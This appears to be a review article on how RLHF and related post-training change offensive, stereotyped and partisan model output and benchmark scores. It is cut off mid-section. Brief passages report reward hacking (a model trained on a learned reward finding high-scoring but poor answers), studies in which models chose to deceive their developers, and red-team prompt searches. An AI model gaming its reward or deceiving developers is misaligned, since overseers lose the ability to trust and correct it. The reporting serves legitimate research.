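# How RLHF Changes Politically Incorrect Output and Benchmark Performance in Language Models

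## Base models, RLHF and the kinds of politically incorrect output

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write answers that people prefer. Developers apply it after a much larger first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate text, much of it from the web. Web text contains slurs, stereotypes and partisan polemic, so a model that imitates it produces them too. RLHF makes such output rarer. Some experiments have also found that RLHF lowers scores on standard tests of ability, which has led to the popular claim that making a model inoffensive makes it less capable.

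In *The Neutral Mask*, the political scientist Tam (2026) gave 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences on political subjects, to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a model Meta released in July 2024. One was the base model, which had been through only the first stage of training, and the other was the assistant Meta built from it. One prompt was "Medicare for All would", which names a proposal for universal public health insurance in the United States. The base model continued with "be a disaster for the American people", repeated the phrase, and then attacked the Democrats. Instead of finishing the sentence, the assistant began a new one that defined Medicare for All as a proposed reform that would cover every citizen.

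The early version was not consistently conservative. It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and it defended diversity programs in the federal government. On both subjects the assistant wrote a neutral description or promised the arguments on each side. Tam also included a prompt about the best way to cook a steak, as a control, and there the two versions gave much the same practical advice. Even so, the assistant opened by calling the matter one of "personal preference" and then started a numbered list. Some of its even-handedness on abortion may therefore be a general habit of answering, which would show on any subject. (Tam's main concern is the inside of the model, where the partisan structure survives the training.)

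### From imitating text to pleasing raters

The first stage is pretraining, in which a developer trains the model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). To predict well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and how different kinds of text continue, since a campaign leaflet and an encyclopedia entry continue the same opening words in different ways.

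A base model, also called a raw or pre-RLHF model, is one that has only been through pretraining. Even a "raw" model may have been trained on curated data. Before training Llama 3.1, Meta removed websites that its safety standards ranked as harmful, and near the end of pretraining it raised the share of very high-quality text. Many developers now end pretraining by training on narrower material, a phase often called mid-training. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) counts mid-training as part of pretraining, so under that definition the result is still a base model.

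A base model continues the text it is given, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that it treats an instruction the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time. When told in French to write a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. This is a sensible continuation, because such sentences often appear in lists of writing exercises, but it is no use to somebody who wanted a story.

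Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It produces an instruct model, which follows instructions. Ouyang and colleagues described the method that later developers have adapted. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number that is higher for answers the contractors would probably have preferred.

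In the reinforcement learning step that followed, the model generated answers to about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned starting point. The reward model replaced human raters at this step, which makes the method affordable but also means that any quirk in the contractors' rankings passes into the model. The procedure doesn't use a list of forbidden words, so offensive answers become rarer to the extent that the contractors ranked them low and the reward model learned the pattern.

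Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result with fewer steps. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DPO also avoids the work of generating new answers during training, which PPO requires.

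### What a comparison of base and instruct models measures

Writers often use "RLHF" loosely for post-training in general, including the mix of methods Meta used for Llama 3.1. Meta post-trained the model in six rounds. In each round it collected new human comparisons, fine-tuned the model, and then applied DPO. Some of the fine-tuning data came from rejection sampling, in which the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and a reward model chose the best. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power on large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests. A year earlier, Meta had used both rejection sampling and PPO for the previous generation, as *Llama 2* (2023) records.

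Llama 3.1 therefore learned from human comparisons and a reward model, without reinforcement learning. Yet the model card (the public data sheet) for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* lists its methods as SFT and "reinforcement learning with human feedback". That wording is defensible only if RLHF means any training on human preferences, not just the method Ouyang and colleagues used.

Recent pipelines are longer still. *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual three parts of a modern recipe, and the reinforcement learning need not involve human feedback. Tam says current reasoning models learn from verifiable rewards, which are based on checkable results such as a program passing its tests. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented recipe, RLHF is the last of several stages. Its developers put it there and kept it short because a model trained long enough on a learned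 reward finds answers that score well without being good.

Most published comparisons set a base model against its instruct version, so they measure the effect of all post-training, not only RLHF. Of the examples Meta used to fine-tune Llama 3.1, about 53% were general English, 21% reasoning and tool use, 15% code, and 8% "exam-like" material. If the instruct model does better on an exam, practice at exams may explain it, and the gain could hide a loss caused by preference training. If it does worse, any stage could be responsible. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared base and instruct versions of larger Llama 3.1 models on forecasting, and they warn that the contrast bundles RLHF with broader post-training. The Medicare example has the same problem, because two completions cannot show whether supervised fine-tuning alone would have produced the neutral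 definition or DPO was necessary.

Separating the effects of the training stages requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between stages. Most developers do not release any, a problem *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) illustrates with Llama 3. The Allen Institute for AI does release them for OLMo 3, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses them. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the checkpoint saved after DPO made more factual claims supported by the evidence than the one saved after SFT. It also refused more questions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then raised the share of claims that were supported. Comparing only the base and finished models could not have shown which stage produced each change, so stage-by-stage evidence deserves more weight when the question is about RLHF in particular.

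### Five things that share one label

Political correctness is the avoidance of language or behavior that might offend or exclude members of particular groups. In public debate, people mostly use the phrase to criticize this avoidance as excessive. "Politically incorrect" is just as loaded, so a study of language models needs a more neutral definition. Here, output is politically incorrect if it is offensive, prejudiced or improperly partisan under a stated standard, such as a company policy or guidelines for raters. At least five kinds of output can meet this definition.

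- Abusive language: slurs, insults or threats aimed at a person or a group.
- Stereotypes about groups, which can be perfectly polite. A model that makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man has insulted nobody.
- One-sided political advocacy, such as the base model's attack on Medicare for All.
- Compliance with a request for offensive text. A user asks for a racist joke, and the model writes one.
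- True or contested statements that offend, for instance an accurate but unwelcome figure about a religious minority.

A model can improve on one of these without improving on another. The Medicare completion contains no rude words, so a filter for abuse would let it through. When a user asks for a racist joke, helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, which is not the case when a model produces a slur unprompted. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same compliant answer could therefore be rated well in training and poorly in the evaluation.

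Early in the project, they also had raters judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they dropped this broad question because it required too much guessing about how somebody would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph does damage in a customer chatbot but may be useful to an engineer building a toxicity detector. Raters instead answered narrower yes-or-no questions, including whether the text denigrated a protected class, whether it expressed an opinion, and whether it expressed a moral judgment.

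Even narrow categories are hard to apply to some ordinary requests. Suppose a student asks what segregationists shouted at Black children outside a newly integrated school, and the answer quotes a slur. The answer reports the slur without aiming it at anyone, so it is not abuse in the sense above. A crude filter would miss this distinction. Meta, for instance, counted "dirty words" to find adult websites in its pretraining data, and counting words does not separate quotation from use. No single policy suits every use of the finished assistant either, since a historian will want the exact word and a company selling software to primary schools may want it masked.

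A crime statistic about an ethnic group is harder to classify because the category depends on the surrounding text. If the user asked for the figure and it is correct, the answer is a true statement that may offend. If the answer adds that members of the group are violent by nature, it becomes a stereotype. If the model includes the figure, unasked, in an answer about immigration that presents only one side, the answer becomes advocacy. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers this last case in its definition of political bias, under which slanted framing or selective evidence can amount to bias "even when individual facts are correct".

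A novelist who asks a model to write a bigoted character's dialogue is asking for offensive text, and a model that writes it has complied. The lines may be abusive toward a group even if the book condemns the character who speaks them. OpenAI publishes its rules for such cases in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behavior. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules that forbid hateful content directed at protected groups and tell models to carry out requests to transform sensitive material. A fictional villain's speech is hateful, but whether it is "directed at" anyone is open to interpretation, so it is unclear which rule applies.

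Standards for political answers differ from one developer to the next. OpenAI grades its models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with each topic phrased from five political angles, from charged liberal to charged conservative. It marks a model down for presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side, or dismissing or amplifying the user's view. It also marks a model down for refusing to discuss politics without good reason, though a more cautious developer might consider that refusal the safe answer.

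Elon Musk's company xAI set a different standard. In July 2025, it changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, so that Grok would not shy away from "politically incorrect" views (Fortune, 2025). The prompt required such claims to be well substantiated with empirical evidence, as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. After Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI removed the permission from Grok 3's prompt, but a similar one appeared in Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Because a system prompt does not retrain a model, this episode is evidence about standards, not about RLHF. A US executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI out of government use, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its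 least biased model yet* (2025), though it was unclear how a company could comply.

Grok's condition also shows why "true but offensive" is a hard category to apply. Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", for use in training. PolitiFact found many falsehoods among the replies, including the claim that second-hand smoke is not real. Someone must check that a statement is true before it can count as a suppressed truth, so the standard requires judging facts as well as offensiveness.

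The standard in RLHF depends partly on who does the rating. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and wrote their instructions. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that they aligned the model to the preferences of these contractors and the researchers who instructed them, not to human values at large. Any finding that RLHF reduced offensive output by some percentage is therefore relative to a standard of this kind, as well as to the standard used in the test.

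### Benchmarks, zero-shot and few-shot

Researchers use benchmarks to test whether post-training has reduced a model's abilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so scores can be compared between models, or for the same model before and after training. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school, university and professional subjects, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. Leading models now score too high on MMLU for it to distinguish them well, but much of the research on RLHF relies on it and other benchmarks from the same period.

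In zero-shot testing, the model gets a task without worked examples. In few-shot testing, the prompt begins with several solved examples (five in "5-shot" testing). The examples do not change the model, but they show what an answer should look like, which a base model needs far more than an instruct model does.

Another example from Ouyang and colleagues shows why. They gave GPT-3 a short computer program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D, and selected none of them, yet it did answer the question in about half of its attempts. When a zero-shot test marks the lettered options as a failure, the failure partly reflects GPT-3 continuing the prompt as if it were a quiz. The study's preference ratings also show that some of the apparent superiority of post-trained models was a matter of format, which a few examples in the prompt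 could supply. Raters preferred the answers of OpenAI's largest post-trained model to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples.

Published score tables do not always hold the test format constant. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Meta reports scores of 79.7 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 83.4 for the instruct version, but the base model was given 25 examples and the instruct model none. On MMLU, both versions were given five examples and scored 66.7 and 69.4, though Meta's model card labels the two accuracy measures slightly differently. The instruct model scored higher on both tests, but because of these differences, the scores do not cleanly measure the gain from post-training.

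The same change in test format can lower one model's score and raise another's. Meta tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on MMLU in two ways, once with five examples and once with none but with instructions to reason in writing before answering (chain of thought). The second format lowered the older model's score from 68.5 to 65.3 and raised the newer model's from 69.4 to 73.0, so the newer model's lead grew from less than one point to almost eight. The number of examples and the written reasoning changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Still, test format can produce a difference of a few points, which is the size of many reported losses from RLHF.

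This leaves two questions, which need different evidence. The first is how RLHF changes each of the five kinds of politically incorrect output, beyond what the rest of post-training does. The second is how RLHF changes measured performance, and in particular whether the drop in scores that researchers call the alignment tax is a real loss of ability and, if so, whether suppressing offensive text causes it.

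## Why pretrained models produce offensive and partisan text

In pretraining, a model gets a better score the more probability it gives to the text that really comes next. For a document x with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training adjusts the model to raise

log π(x) = log π(x₁) + log π(x₂ | x₁) + log π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

where π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability that the model gave to the third token after the first two. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compare this standard objective with alternatives that take human preferences into account. Under the standard one, a token inside a slur counts as much as a token inside a recipe, and nothing in the formula marks a voice as unacceptable.

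Suppose the same half sentence appears on 100 web pages, and three of them continue it with an insult. The model scores best if it gives insults a probability of 3%. Lowering that to 0.1% would gain it about 2.9 units of log probability over the 97 polite pages but lose it 10.2 over the three rude ones. Stereotypes in polite text, such as the nurse who is always a woman, arise the same way.

A model therefore can't score well by learning only one respectable style. It has to learn many styles, including the forum troll's, and infer from the preceding words which one to continue, so the prompt in effect determines the style of the output.

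CTRL, a model from 2019, makes the selection explicit. Its training documents were labeled by source, and a user picks a source by putting its label at the start of the prompt. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) compared the label for Wikipedia with the label for general web links. With nothing else in the prompt, the Wikipedia label led to much milder text. Adding half a sentence from the web removed most of the difference. CTRL then produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 44% of harmless prompts under the Wikipedia label, and for 50% under the web label. The half-sentence is also evidence about what kind of page the model is continuing, and it apparently outweighed the label.

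### How often base models turn toxic

Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in two, and used the first half as a prompt. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each. Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave every continuation a toxicity score, which estimates the probability that readers would find a text rude or disrespectful enough to make them leave a discussion. The researchers counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

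GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. These figures are dated, since GPT-3 is from 2020 and few people now use a base model directly, but later work still relies on the test.

The second figure is the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations, so the share of GPT-3's output that was toxic could be much lower than half. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk p per continuation, that chance would be 1 − (1 − p)²⁵, which equals 0.5 when p is about 2.7%. The same calculation gives about 7.8% for the toxic prompts.

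The risk actually varied a great deal between prompts. Every model in the study, including those the researchers had tried to detoxify, produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more for the same 327 prompts. Some of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocent-looking ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". The true average was higher than 2.7% because the risk was uneven and a prompt that yielded ten toxic continuations counted only once.

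The prompts were also more likely than ordinary text to draw toxic continuations. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Half of the full sentences therefore scored 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the openings used as prompts did, so more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts came from sentences that were toxic as a whole. A good predictor should consider a toxic continuation likely after such an opening. But even without a prompt, GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, produced at least one toxic text in about a third of its sets of 25 attempts.

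All these numbers depend on Perspective, which makes mistakes. Its scores agreed with Gehman and colleagues' own judgments on 88% of 100 web documents, but only 80% of 100 texts generated by GPT-2. Perspective and similar classifiers also systematically overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace this bias to the classifiers' training examples. Raters who do not know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the names of these groups appear disproportionately often in comments that raters correctly label toxic. A classifier trained on those ratings then associates the names themselves with toxicity. A low toxicity score is evidence that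 a text lacks abusive language, but the text may still contain polite stereotypes or partisan claims.

### Toxic text in the training data

To find where the toxicity came from, Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective over WebText, the collection of web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. In WebText, 4.3% of documents scored at least 0.5 for toxicity, against 2.1% in OpenWebText, even though OpenAI had excluded pages from a list of offensive Reddit communities. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. In OpenWebText, news sites with poor ratings for factual reliability had a larger share of toxic articles.

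An audit of this kind shows that the model had offensive text to imitate, but not that imitation caused the output. To test for cause, the researchers continued GPT-2's pretraining on selected documents, about 150,000 in all. After training on non-toxic documents, the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. Training on toxic documents raised it to 77%. Since the two versions differed only in their extra text, this is good evidence that the text caused the difference.

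Further training made toxic text from GPT-2 less likely but did not eliminate it. The milder version still produced toxic text at least once for 59% of the toxic prompts, down from 88%. Banning a list of a few hundred profanities and slurs had even less effect, lowering the figure for non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%, so most of the problem evidently did not lie in those words.

### Partisan text in the training data

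In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined training data for political leaning, as Gehman and colleagues had for toxicity. They sampled hundreds of thousands of documents from the training corpora of three openly documented models and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right.

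Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus. The ratio was 1.8 to 1 in Dolma 3, the main corpus for OLMo 3; 2.3 to 1 in RefinedWeb, which Falcon 2 was trained on; and 2.6 to 1 in the Pile, the corpus for Pythia. The study's average is higher, at about 3 to 1, because it includes two post-training datasets that lean further left. About 2 to 1 is a better summary for base models.

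The real imbalance may be somewhat larger. In a test on human-labeled news articles, the sorting method recognized 75% of the right-leaning articles but 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it tended to label the rest neutral. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets pointed in the same direction.

Ceron and colleagues then tested whether models take the positions most common in their training data. For eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they compared the balance of support and opposition in each corpus with the model's answers to questions from European voting-advice websites. The correlation was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

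This is weaker evidence than the experiment with GPT-2. Each correlation uses only eight data points, and nobody changed the training data to see whether the answers would change. The corpora's positions on the eight issues also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model that matches its own corpus would match the others nearly as well. The result fits the imitation account but doesn't rule out other explanations.

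A left-leaning corpus is compatible with the conservative attack on Medicare for All that Tam got from the Llama base model. The ratio is an average over all subjects, whereas a prompt picks out a small region of the corpus. Ceron and colleagues found that right-leaning documents paid more attention to taxation, markets and gun laws, and left-leaning ones to housing, renewable energy and minority rights. The mix that follows the words "Medicare for All would" could easily lean right in a corpus that leans left overall. (Meta has not released the corpus, so nobody outside the company can check.)

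### Removing offensive text before training

If a model imitates what it reads, removing offensive text from its training data should make its output less offensive. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested this at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages that already excluded pages containing listed "bad" words. They then trained the same model from scratch on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents.

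With that filter, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 44% to 17%. For toxic prompts, it fell from 87% to 41%. Human raters also judged the output less toxic. But the remaining high scores had become unreliable, since the raters considered most of the texts that Perspective rated as very likely toxic to be harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

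The filter made the model considerably less capable. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. It predicted ordinary C4 text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Raters still saw little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible its writing was.

The strict filter discarded 78% of the corpus, nearly all of it harmless, since only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more. Losing so much ordinary text could fully explain the drop, so the result doesn't show that a model needs toxic text to finish a passage. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) separates the two explanations, though only in very small models. Removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful reduced social bias and slightly hurt performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance just as much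 but did not reduce bias as much. In that experiment, performance fell because the models had less text, not because the removed text was toxic.

In the DeepMind experiment, filtering raised the model's prediction error by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. A filter is meant to make the model worse at predicting toxic text, but this is a problem if somebody later wants the model to recognize abuse. A toxicity classifier built on the filtered model's internal representations was a little less accurate than one built on the original model's.

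Filtering also worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others, because the classifier's bias affected which documents it removed. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about actresses. Text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest of the ethnic categories to predict, but the model's predictions of it worsened the most. Tweets in African American English were already hard for the original model to predict, and filtering hurt predictions of them more than predictions of tweets in what linguists call White-aligned English.

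Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with methods that act after pretraining, so filtering is not the only cause. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method, which steers GPT-2's internal states away from whatever a toxicity classifier flags, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method had adjustable strength. Before the researchers applied it, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on African American English than on White-aligned versions of the same tweets. At the highest strength, it was almost 400 times higher.

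Filters have not become much more accurate in the five years since these experiments. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters that developers use or have documented for pretraining, including the word list behind C4. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the word list accounted for 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two annotators, both linguistics students, read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters would have removed. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this percentage is not an error rate for the web as a whole.

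The audit also shows that toxicity filters do little to remove partisan text. One of the 500 sentences accused the Democrats of letting in "massive numbers of foreigners" to gain voters, and all four filters kept it. An annotator also wanted to keep it, because removing it would mean losing a political point of view. A developer who wanted less partisan pretraining data would need a different filter and would have to decide which opinions count as partisan.

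A more precise filter might waste less text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which suppressed the unwanted ability just as well with less harm to other abilities. They tested this on medical knowledge, not offensive text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) asks whether developers with a lot of computing power should filter at all, since filters shrink the supply of text while larger models need more of it. That study covers low-quality text in general, of which toxic text is only one kind.

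### Labelling the text instead

Korbak and colleagues used a method called conditional training, which keeps the offensive text in the corpus but labels it. A classifier scores every sentence, each sentence gets a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, and the model trains on the marked text in the usual way. The model still learns what abuse looks like, but it learns to associate abuse with the "bad" marker. To get a polite answer, the user starts the output with the "good" marker. CTRL uses the same approach, but its markers indicate the text's source instead of its toxicity.

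The average toxicity score of the model's unprompted text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Accuracy on LAMBADA was slightly higher than after normal pretraining, and results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, were about the same. Filtering the same corpus also made the output much less toxic, but it lowered LAMBADA accuracy. On this evidence, a model can become far less offensive without getting worse at standard tests if it is still trained on the offensive text.

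These results call for caution because the models had only 124 million parameters and the same classifier marked the training text and graded the output. The grading therefore missed any errors the classifier made consistently. Xu and colleagues expected models of this type to inherit the classifier's bias against minority dialects, which LAMBADA and GLUE don't measure. The protection was also incomplete. When another language model searched for prompts that would provoke offensive replies, it kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds.

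Timing made a large difference. When Korbak and colleagues introduced the markers after 50% or 90% of normal pretraining, the models did not become as inoffensive as those that had seen markers from the start. Gehman and colleagues had earlier added similar markers to a finished GPT-2, with almost no effect; the figure for non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 44%. These results don't establish whether RLHF, which also comes late, is similarly limited. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but left it out of the comparison because they could not get it to work as well as supervised fine-tuning.

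### Adding offensive text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, which made up between zero and 25% of the data. They then applied several methods of reducing toxicity to each version and tested the results on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the prediction error on ordinary web text.

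| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, no 4chan | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering of internal states | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |

The base model trained partly on 4chan was clearly worse than the one trained only on clean text. After DPO, it was less than half as toxic as the clean-text model, with almost no increase in prediction error. Supervised fine-tuning helped much less. When 4chan made up more than 10 to 15% of the training data, the results after DPO began to worsen again.

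Li and colleagues attribute this to how a model stores concepts. If its training data contains little abuse, its representation of abuse is vague and overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it disturbs those too. More examples make the representation more distinct, so later training can target it. The researchers support this with a toy model and with measurements of OLMo's internal states. The explanation is plausible, but the result comes from a one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. The best share of toxic text could be quite different for a large model, and most web corpora already contain some.

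The finding fits a pattern that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes. When documents related to biological weapons were filtered out of the training data, models lacked knowledge of the subject, and it was hard to add through later training. Filtering for toxicity has not given comparable protection. The paper suggests this is because a biological threat depends on precise facts, which a model cannot supply if it never read them, whereas being rude takes no special knowledge. If this is right, success in filtering dangerous knowledge is weak evidence that filtering offensive text will work.

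Developers can also add examples of good behavior to the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that included about 1% synthetic stories and articles in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then had the models choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving the developers, in a range of scenarios. Adding the synthetic text reduced the base model's share of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, models trained with the synthetic text still chose harmful actions much less often than those trained without it.

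The unmodified model averaged 49% across seven benchmarks, while the versions with added text averaged 45 to 47%. A version with text about AI filtered out and nothing added averaged 48%. When the synthetic text was added throughout pretraining, the score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell from 85% to 74%, but the score for following instructions did not change. Because pretraining is expensive, each version was trained only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. These results also don't measure how removing offensive text affects benchmark scores, because the added documents were about how AI systems behave and had nothing to do with slurs or stereotypes.

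Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra stories about AI systems that behave badly, and the result was similar to that of the 4chan experiment. Before post-training, this model made harmful choices more often than the unmodified base model (51% against 45%). After both models received the same post-training, it made them less often.

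## How RLHF makes such output rarer, and by how much

A model learns from its pretraining text how to continue an insult, and RLHF makes that continuation less probable. The drop is larger when raters strongly prefer other answers to the offensive one, and smaller when training heavily penalizes the model for diverging from its behavior before RLHF.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Raters work from written guidelines. In their final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors that a harmless answer treats people with respect, does not denigrate members of a group, and contains no sexual or violent material unless the user asked for it. In borderline cases, contractors were told to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The researchers had also screened contractors on how well they spotted sensitive speech, looking for roughly 75% agreement.

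A ranking of several answers contains many pairwise comparisons. Four ranked answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The reward model learns from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the formula assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that human choices reflect those strengths with some noise. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ is

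P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

where r is the reward. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, since adding the same number to both leaves the probability unchanged. A gap of zero means a 50% chance that the rater prefers y₁, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

The reward model is a modified language model, trained to minimize −log P, where P is the probability it assigns to the raters' choices. If it scores the preferred answer 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.05. If it scores the preferred answer 3 points lower, the loss is about 3.05, so large mistakes dominate the training.

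Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models correctly predicted 72% of choices by contractors whose rankings were in the training data and 70% of choices by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another about as often. But the comparisons do not record why an answer lost. It may have been insulting or rambling, so the reward model has to learn from many examples which features raters dislike.

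### The objective and its optimum

In the next step, the language model trains to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this step, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The KL divergence, KL(π, π₀), is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers generated by π. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as π favors answers that π₀ rarely gave. β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given amount of change.

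Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer to each prompt every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, so a model that strays too far gets unreliable scores.

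The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the new probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian updating, in which the old model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

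Suppose the old model gives an offensive answer to some prompt 3% of the time and an acceptable one otherwise, and the offensive answer's reward is 3 lower. With β = 1, the odds of the offensive answer shrink by a factor of exp(3), about 20, and its probability falls to about 0.15%. With β = 0.5, the odds shrink by a factor of exp(6), about 400, and the probability falls to about 0.008%.

The probability of an offensive answer never reaches zero, because with any finite reward the formula multiplies the old probability by a positive number. At 0.15%, a million answers to such prompts would include about 1,500 offensive ones. Korbak and colleagues contrast the standard objective with a target that gives every text containing a curse zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

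The starting probability matters as well as the reward gap. The table shows the formula's results when the offensive answer's reward is always 3 below the alternative's.

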